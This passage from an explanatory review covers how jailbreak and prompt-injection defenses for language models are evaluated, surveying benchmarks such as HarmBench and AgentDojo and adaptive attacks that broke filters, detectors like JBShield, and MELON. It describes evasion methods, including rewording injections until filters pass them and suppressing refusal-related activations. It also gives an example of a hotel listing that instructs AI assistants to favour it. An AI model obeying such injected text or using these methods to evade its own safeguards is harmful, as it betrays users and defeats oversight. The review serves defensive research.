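Attacks can be tuned to familiar models too. For years, researchers tried new attacks mostly on the same two adversarially trained networks. On one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, the two best attacks in 2021 differed by only 0.03 points. The RobustBench team published many of the ranked models, which anyone can load with a few lines of code, so that researchers can test attacks on a wider range.

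A fixed test also becomes outdated as attacks improve. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models while running each model about 1/38 as many times. The RobustBench team had promised to switch to a new standard if one consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. Switching would require retesting every listed model, but until then the ranking relies on an attack that is no longer the strongest.

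### Comparing the attacks themselves

The strength of even a standard attack depends on how it is implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image. This limit covered both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

Their score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest adversarial changes that any of the attacks found. For the images that a model at first classifies correctly, it can be written as

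$$\xi=\frac{\sum_i\big(\varepsilon_0-\min(d_i,\varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_i\big(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*\big)}$$

Here d_i is the size of the change the attack needs for image i, d_i* is the smallest change any attack found for that image, and ε₀ is the largest d_i*. Suppose the smallest known changes for three images are 2, 4 and 6, and an attack needs 2, 5 and 8. The numerator is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 and the denominator is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, so the attack scores 83%. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%.

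On CIFAR-10 with max-norm changes, the two forms of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100% in any category, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does.

The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code ran it. A version of APGD in one popular library scored 77.5% instead of 97.5% because it made five random starts by default instead of one, and so used up its allowance of passes too early. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, apparently because the original used cross-entropy by default and the other used the loss that Croce and Hein had invented to replace it. A paper that reports only that a defense withstood APGD therefore leaves out the code and settings used, which readers need to interpret the result.

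Cinà and colleagues ran nearly all the attacks with default settings. Their ranking can help a researcher choose a good attack to start from, but it does not show which attack would be strongest once adapted to a particular defense.

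## What attack and robustness mean for language models

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because there is usually no single correct answer and no agreed limit on what the attacker can do. The main attacks on them are jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model, and prompt injections, in which a third party attacks the user through text the model reads.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules. Suppose a school sets up an AI homework tutor to give hints but never full answers. A pupil who gets the answer by posing as a teacher has jailbroken the tutor. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by placing text where the model will read it. For example, a user asks an assistant to find a good hotel, and one hotel's listing includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend it above all others. If the assistant obeys, the user gets bad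 advice.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, the model has no formal way to tell the two apart. The danger is greater if the model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as an email account or a payment system.

### Families of defense

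The simplest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. A developer can remind the model of its rules before each conversation. To defend against prompt injection, the developer can mark where outside material begins and ends, or repeat the user's request after it. These defenses work only as well as the model follows instructions. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a safety reminder against jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. Of the attacks that succeeded without the reminder, it prevented 94% on one small model and 1% on another.

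Further training changes the model itself, so that it refuses harmful requests or ignores injected instructions. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial training to language models by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improving some of them against the model throughout its training. The attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% on the next most robust model. The gain was smaller against other kinds of attack, as it had been for image classifiers trained on a single weak attack.

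A filter is a separate program, usually another model, that checks the input before the main model reads it or the output before the user sees it. Developers can add one without changing the main model. But a filter is a classifier that attackers can try to fool, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests.

Hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside material, not the user's request, probably prompted them. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the secret word may stay secret, but designers should assume attackers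 know the method.

The last family of defenses limits what an agent can do, even if it follows malicious instructions in the text it reads. In one version, the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside material and cannot use the others. An agent that has to summarize emails can then read them but not send any. Debenedetti and colleagues found this particularly effective, as only 7.5% of their attacks succeeded. It fails if the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, as in 17% of their test cases, or if the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. It also cannot stop the attack in the hotel listing, because making a bad recommendation requires no extra tool.

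### No budget and no exact goal

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. Jailbreaks are one of its main examples. ICML published a later version in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

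The problem is harder to define partly because the attacker has no budget. An altered picture of a frog must still show a frog, but the developer of a language model wants to prevent the forbidden reply whatever the user wrote. For a forbidden behavior b, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{z}\,J(f(z),b)$$

where z is any text, f(z) is the model's reply, and J is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Unlike the definition for images, this one sets no distance ε, so researchers have no common budget at which to compare two defenses.

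The definition of an attack still seems to need some limit. Rando and colleagues mention a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The reply is harmful, but the user already had the text, and no agreed rule settles whether this counts as an attack. Reviewers also cannot rely on the gray-picture argument, which showed that some robustness figures for images were impossible. A language model that refuses every request really does have a jailbreak success rate of 0%, so even a perfect score could be true. Researchers therefore have to measure how useful the defended model remains, which is harder than measuring accuracy on clean images because people use language models for so many tasks.

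The other difficulty is J itself, because "harmful" has no exact definition. Non-experts may be unable to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what it should refuse, even if it does it badly, such as by writing faulty code. This separates a model's safety from its competence, but it means that an attack counted as successful may produce nothing dangerous.

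An attack may also produce only information that is already public. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. Answers were available for about half of the requests from the two older collections, but for none of the HarmBench requests that came with their own background material.

### Searching through text

PGD moves pixel values slightly up or down, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token such as "cat" cannot be changed by a small amount.

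The best-known gradient-based attack on language models, GCG, uses gradients to guess which tokens to replace and then tests the guesses. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose 20 tokens. GCG needs this many queries mainly because its gradients are much less informative than PGD's. PGD searches the roughly 10^3,780 altered versions of the frog picture in a few dozen steps, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 10^100 sequences of 20.

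GCG also has to pursue a substitute goal, since J gives no gradient. It minimizes

$$L(z)=-\log p(t\mid z)$$

where p(t | z) is the probability that the model begins its reply to z with an agreeable phrase t, such as "Sure". In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, this loss is not consistent. A model can begin by agreeing and then write nothing harmful, or refuse at first and then comply anyway.

Gradient-based attacks on language models often fail even when no defense masks the gradients, so their failure is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for image classifiers.

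Human attackers matter much more for language models than for image classifiers. A person can't tell by looking at a small image which of its 3,072 values to change, but anyone who writes well can rephrase a request, invent a story around it or build up to it over several messages, and may learn from a refusal what to try next. Rando and colleagues note that such strategies are hard to optimize automatically because they depend on meaning. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares attacks on language models to ordinary computer security, where people devise the best attacks with the help of tools. In its 2025 tests, people collectively did better than an automated search. It advises researchers to attack their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to attack them too.

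Results from human attackers are hard to turn into a score. If 1% of the attempts in a public contest succeed, the defense may be strong or most of the contestants may be beginners. The success rate is less informative than whether anyone succeeded and how much skill and time the contestants had.

### Judges that make mistakes

A large test produces far more replies than people can read, so researchers usually use an automated judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. Early judges searched the reply for certain phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with this method, the success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the model was allowed to write. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained an open model as the judge, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

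Judges that are themselves language models have other faults. Some count every reply that is not a refusal as harmful, and an attack can fool the judge along with the model under test. Rando and colleagues describe a further problem, especially awkward for peer review, that arises when a defense contains a filter similar to the judge. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful replies and the judge recognizes 80 of them. If the defense uses the same judge as a filter, it blocks those 80. The measured success rate falls from 80% to 0%, but 20 harmful replies still reach the user.

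Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. They measured the gap between the attack success rates that people and the judge reported:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=|\alpha_h-\alpha_j|$$

Here α_h is the rate according to people and α_j is the rate according to the judge. A panel of models that examined each reply from several angles was off by 0.34 percentage points, while a single model answering yes or no was off by 11.66. The mistakes often came from relying on words such as "sure" or misjudging harmful material presented as fiction.

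This measure can make a judge look better than it is, because opposite errors cancel out. A judge that misses ten harmful replies and wrongly flags ten harmless ones has a gap of zero. The panel also did very well on a measure without this flaw, but it used about 18 times as many tokens as a simpler judge.

Judges are least reliable when an attacker optimizes against their scores. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker had to make a model produce a phrase of the attacker's choice. It settled on a string repeated many times, which language models tend to continue anyway, so its high score was almost no evidence about the defense.

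### Models that change

Someone who downloads an image classifier can attack the same weights years later, but many leading language models run only on a company's servers, and the company can update them without saying so. Rando and colleagues write that developers often respond to a reported jailbreak by adding a filter or training the model against that attack. This protects users, but if an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or only resists that attack. They also may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it.

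### How far the argument holds

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "frog" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions.

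A newer model can be harder to jailbreak on average and still be vulnerable to a particular attack. Xu and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, and never on o1-mini, from 2024. Averaged over 13 attacks, o1-mini had the lowest success rate of the ten models they tested, at 16.8%. But an attack that hides the request inside another task still succeeded on o1-mini 68.5% of the time, and a sensible attacker would choose that one. Rando and colleagues accept that average robustness may have improved but see little progress in the worst case.

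Their argument is weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker often wants a specific action. AgentDojo simulates office software, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. After each test, ordinary code checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also take control of the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also counts these exact checks as an advantage.

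Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, although a table in the ICML version still lists defining success as a challenge. Checks for whether an attack succeeded do have gaps. One attack in AgentDojo tried to make the agent book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent never did both, but it often did one. In the human contest run for *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automatic checks were sometimes wrong, and people had to rule on appeals.

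The other difficulties mostly remain. The attacker controls only part of what the agent reads, but can write anything in that part. The search for an attack may be even harder than it is for jailbreaks, because an agent can take many steps that the attacker never sees. Even a carefully built simulated bank also differs from a real one.

Prompt injection also casts doubt on Rando and colleagues' claim that there is little hope of building defenses on principled foundations. If an agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, injected text cannot add a step to the plan. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test such defenses because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defenses are the closest that language models have to the certificates available for some image classifiers. However, an agent with a fixed plan can't do tasks in which the next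 step depends on what it has just read.

### What a fixed set of prompts can show

Because strong attacks take so much work, many researchers test defenses on prompts or tasks that others have already collected. HarmBench, a common choice for jailbreaks, lists 510 behaviors that a model should refuse and reserves 410 of them for testing. An attack method then has to turn each behavior into a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one method, but no method worked on every model. A test becomes static when researchers run only the plain requests or reuse prompts written for an earlier model.

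AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, divided among four settings. It pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9). Its main built-in attack inserts nearly the same message each time, telling the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before the user's task.

Testing models against the same collection of attacks lets researchers compare them and notice when an update makes a model worse. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo. A high attack success rate also proves that the defense fails.

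A low success rate may mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack for this reason. AgentDojo therefore also gives the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request, to check whether the model can do it. The rate may also be low because the model saw the test prompts in training, though Xu and colleagues concluded that this did not explain newer models' gains on HarmBench.

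The most important explanation is that the defense may recognize only the wording of the attack. If a defense stops all 629 AgentDojo cases, simple statistics suggest that the attack's true success rate is below about 0.5%. But this estimate applies only to the message tested, because all 629 cases use the same attack. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. When the built-in message addressed GPT-4o as "Claude", the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%, so an attacker who started with the wrong name could nearly double the success rate by correcting it.

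Even without learning anything from failure, an attacker gains from trying again. If each new version of an attack has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k versions succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the defense looks strong when tested once, but the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 92%. An attacker who studies each failure should need fewer attempts.

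Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at particular defenses. Their own attack, which they called adaptive, chose the best of four fixed messages for each case. This raised the success rate by about another ten percentage points, but none of the messages was designed to counter a defense. Repeating the user's request worked well as a defense against their message, but they warned that it would probably not withstand an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* later confirmed this.

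## Whether the standard reached jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

Researchers who propose defenses for language models now say in many papers that adaptive attacks are necessary, but nobody appears to have counted how many of them run one. Those who do may run one that is too weak to show much about the defense. Outsiders who have repeated the tests with more effort have usually found the defenses much weaker than their inventors reported.

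### Early warnings

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who had worked on RobustBench, brought the idea to jailbreaks early. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), they took their definition of an adaptive attack from Tramèr and colleagues and applied it to models trained to refuse harmful requests. ICLR published the paper in 2025.

"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" chose a method for each model based on what its interface revealed. If the interface showed the probabilities of the model's next words, the paper used random search, which needs no gradients. For the other models, it reused attacks that had worked elsewhere or exploited features of the company's interface. In the main results, with GPT-4 as the judge, the attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests for each of the 14 models, including GPT-4o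 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of the 14 was the adversarially trained model from HarmBench, which had resisted the attack used in its training. The highest earlier attack success rate that Andriushchenko and colleagues list for it is 61%, on a different set of requests. The model had learned to resist optimized token strings but was very sensitive to prompts containing an example of the unwanted behavior. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single attack method works on every model.

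"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" reports a 100% attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4. The paper warns, based on manual inspection of the replies, that GPT-4 wrongly counted several failures on Claude 2.1 as successes. Most of the targets were ordinary commercial or open models, not defenses published with robustness claims.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight published kinds of defense on two agents built on small open models. They knew of no earlier study that had tried adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defenses for agents. They assumed white-box access and fitted an attack to each defense. Against detectors, they added an evasion term to the attack's loss, as researchers had done with images. Against a filter that rejects improbable text,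 they searched for strings that read more naturally. In 100 test cases, the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense.

Part of that result reflects how weak the original attacks were. One of the agents followed the original injections only 9% of the time with no defense at all, so a stronger attack would probably have raised the figure whether or not it was adaptive. Two of the defenses allow a fairer comparison, because Zhan and colleagues also attacked them with strings that they had optimized against an undefended agent:

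| Defense | Agent's model | String optimized without the defense | String adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Reject improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrase outside text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrase outside text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks in both columns used optimization, so most of the difference should come from adapting to the defense. In the third row, the generic attack was already enough to show that the defense did not work.

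Zhan and colleagues did not attack combinations of defenses or measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary tasks. They tested only six of the eight defenses on Llama3-8B because the other two did not suit that agent's fixed format.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The largest test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 paper that USENIX Security later accepted. The researchers picked twelve recent, well-known defenses, with techniques ranging from a few added sentences in the prompt to adversarial training. They tested each defense with whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to beat it.

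They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attack, GCG, which they ran on only one defense because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- A language model that proposes attacks, sees the defended system's response and a score, and learns from them by reinforcement learning, so that its own weights change as it goes.
- A search that keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them, using feedback from earlier attempts.
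- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can carry out, as in cryptography. But they would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

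The search needed little computation. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case, and successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. GCG needs thousands of times as many queries. The feedback the search received is a fairer reason to call the attack unrealistic. When attacking a filter, for example, it received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might never see.

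The table shows the main automated result for each defense. The tests differ, so the figures are not a ranking.

| Defense | What it does | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
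| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents in mind | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters outside text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters outside text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside text | Search | 71% |
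| Model Armor | Filters outside text | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Search | 95% |

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was far above the 2% its developers had reported on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The defense did slow attackers slightly. The search needed a median of 37 queries to succeed against it, compared with 14 against its base model.

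A search for attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense, and 95% of the time with its description and code. The attack relied on MELON giving the agent a different task in its second run, so the injected text could include instructions for different behavior in each run.

Data Sentinel's developers tested the detector against GCG and their own adaptive attacks, and reported that it missed almost none. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning also did badly at first, so ending the test early would have made Data Sentinel look robust. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attacks that partly worked, and it improved quickly from there.

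### What the headline figures leave out

The researchers summarize their results as a success rate above 90% for most of the defenses, where most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The rates depend heavily on the underlying model. These are the results on 80 cases from AgentDojo for two of the four models they tried, with the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed when nobody attacked it:

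| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
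| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. These rates are below 90%, but even 47% is far too high for an agent that can send money. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break this model too, which is plausible, but they did not show it.

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time. A new defense tested on that model with AgentDojo's standard message would therefore get a perfect score whether or not it worked.

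For the two prompting defenses, the researchers contrast success rates above 95% under adaptive attacks with rates as low as 1% under fixed ones. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist fixed injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting did little even against the fixed attack, lowering its success rate only from 30% to 28%.

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of that resistance may come from blocking too much text. A looser setting would be more useful, but nobody knows how much of the protection would remain.

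As a group, people did better than the search. Both had attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for each combination, at least one person succeeded. But this compares one run of the search with many people. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contestants were only partly adaptive attackers. The organizers had not told them that the system might contain a defense, so they could only react to what they saw the agent do. Even so, they found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The researchers recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defense, and such testers would presumably have done better.

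### Was practice worse than in image research?

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that testing of language-model defenses is strictly worse than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. It cites papers that reuse old prompts or run a standard attack unchanged, but does not count how many papers do better.

The claim is hard to defend if taken literally. A decade earlier, Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an existing attack that they had not adapted. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no image defenses were tested adaptively even in 2017. Practice in 2025 could not have been much worse than that, since Data Sentinel had at least tried to adapt its attacks.

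A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. The early image researchers usually ran their attack, however weak, on the defended network, so it produced new adversarial images for that network. Someone who tests a defense on a list of old jailbreaks doesn't search for new attacks against it. The equivalent for images would be testing a new classifier only on pictures that had fooled a different one. Researchers in 2025 also had ten years of published warnings, though they had no equivalent of PGD for finding good attacks efficiently.

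The twelve defenses were not a random sample, so their failure does not show what share of all published defenses would fail. But they work in such different ways that a single flaw cannot explain the results.

### New tests in 2026

By 2026 the expectation of adaptive evaluation was explicit. Derya and Sunar (2026) write in *Revisiting JBShield* that "adaptive evaluation has become a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims." *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a defense paper from November 2026, refers to adaptive attack in its title and cites both Tramèr and colleagues and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

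JBShield, the defense Derya and Sunar study, shows that the expectation is harder to meet than to state. It checks a language model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful requests and one with jailbreaks, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 for each signal and a jailbreak scores 0.8 and 0.9, an attacker can avoid detection by lowering either score below 0.5.

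The JBShield paper tested its defense against a modified version of GCG that tried to weaken the harmfulness signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, and reported an attack success rate of 0%. This was an adaptive attack by the usual definition, but strengthening the jailbreak signal does not help evade the detector, so part of the attack's objective was useless.

Derya and Sunar instead lowered the harmfulness signal while suppressing the activity that leads the model to refuse. Their attack got past the detector and produced a harmful answer in 46.2% of cases on average across five configurations, and in 53.4% at best. When they also switched on the part of JBShield that tries to counteract an attack, the highest rate was 30.7%. The earlier attack had used a reasonable search with a poorly chosen objective, a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues had also found in several image defenses.

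They then proposed their own detector, which compares the model's activity at several layers with normal activity. Their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a more serious test than most new defenses get, but it covers one family of attacks, and the researchers were testing a defense they wanted to publish, as in JBShield's first test.

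#### How large is the gap?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried to measure how much fixed tests overstate robustness to prompt injection. They took representative defenses from four families and recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 points.

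These figures probably overstate what adaptation contributed. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset", because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, some of the increase would have appeared without adaptation. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show whether this happened.

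Their own defense trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request, instead of looking for suspicious text. It did well in a small test of six adaptive attacks, each run on 40 cases. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 240 attempts (2.92%) on one model and 9 of 240 (3.75%) on the other.

A harder test would concentrate on attacks whose goal resembles the user's. If a user asks for a hotel and the injected text recommends one, following the recommendation looks consistent with the request. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that existing defenses have fundamental difficulty with such attacks in *PIArena*, a testing platform presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They also report that leading defenses are vulnerable to adaptive attacks in general.

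Researchers have also begun to build adaptive attacks into benchmarks. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites AgentDojo's injections to suit each defense, using few queries. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had succeeded against PIGuard at least 49% of the time on each of the four models tested. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but an adaptive benchmark that uses few queries may well miss some of a defense's weaknesses. Like AutoAttack, such a benchmark is more useful for exposing bad defenses than for confirming good ones.

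#### Adapting or just trying again

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML in 2026, had one language model attack another over several rounds. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. In 21 scenarios, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

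Repetition alone could account for much of this increase. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, in the middle of the reported range. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require comparing these attackers with others that also get 15 attempts but never see a reply.

The averages also hid large differences between models. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against the Claude model and 7% against GPT-5.4. If an attacker can choose the scenario, the 60% rate matters more than the average.

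Some developers now report results by number of attempts. Adaptive prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

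#### A filter that never leaked

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that adaptive attacks did not break one defense at all. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them, learning from each reply. Of the nine setups they compared, five that used a single defense other than output filtering failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. None of the five had fully failed after 25 rounds, so a test of that length would have made them look much better.

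The two setups with output filtering never leaked in 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the hidden instructions, and no prompt can override it. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the reply for the secrets and for long phrases from the instructions, which is almost exactly what the filter does. The filter would therefore block any leak that their scoring could detect. If the model had spelled a secret backward, both would have missed it. Rando and colleagues had warned about this problem.

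Their results also partly contradict their conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but the highest score was 0.10. Each secret counts for 0.30 in their scoring, so no attack revealed a complete secret in a form they could detect. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and they recommend the company's tools for checking output filters.

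Fixed code is still a sensible place for a security rule, and an exact check is easy to understand and verify. But the study shows only that the filter stops word-for-word leaks, which is much narrower than stopping prompt injection.

### Defenses that restrict an agent's actions

The same reasoning favors defenses that use ordinary code to decide what an agent may do. CaMeL has the agent plan its steps before it reads outside material, records where each piece of data came from, and checks before every tool call whether the call may use that data. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL allowed no successful injections within its threat model and completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

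Neither defense seems to have faced the kind of attack that broke the twelve defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out CaMeL, and so did He and colleagues, who say a fair comparison needs tasks in which the agent's choices depend on outside material. *AutoDojo* did test defenses of this general type and found that some gave real protection against its attacks, which are designed to need few resources.

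Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a small company, tested Progent with an adaptive attack that used a single handwritten template. On an agent built on a small open model, Progent lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

An adaptive attack should not do worse than a fixed one, because an attacker who knows the defense can always use the fixed attack. The 2.6% therefore suggests that the template was weak and is little evidence that Progent is strong. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the test one small data point and say a stronger, optimized attack remains to be tried. They did not test CaMeL.

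They also understate how much others have done. Their abstract says that researchers have validated all such defenses only on fixed attacks, but later they credit Progent's inventors with adaptive attacks on the language model that updates its rules. That model was a sensible target because, unlike the code that enforces the rules, it might be persuaded. CaMeL's inventors also looked for weaknesses in their own design and showed that permitted actions can leak information indirectly.

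To get past a defense like CaMeL or Progent, an attacker has to find something harmful that the rules allow, or get the rules changed. Most of the successful attacks on the twelve defenses used some form of rewording an injection until a filter accepted it, which is the wrong test for these defenses. There are good reasons to expect them to hold up better than filters or training, but a strong independent attack on either CaMeL or Progent would be much better evidence.

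### What authors and reviewers do

No survey seems to have counted how many 2026 papers on jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses included an adaptive attack. For backdoor defenses, Abad and colleagues reported that about 58% of papers had considered an adaptive attacker. For language models there are only general statements, such as the remark in *AutoDojo* that most prompt-injection defenses are tested only against a benchmark's handwritten attacks.

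Some researchers do test their own defenses adaptively. The inventors of Data Sentinel, JBShield and Progent all used some form of adaptive attack, and outsiders later broke the first two defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports adaptive attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60% across tests of Data Sentinel, MELON and a newer defense called DRIFT. For language models, as for images, authors' own adaptive attacks have often been too weak to reveal a defense's weaknesses.

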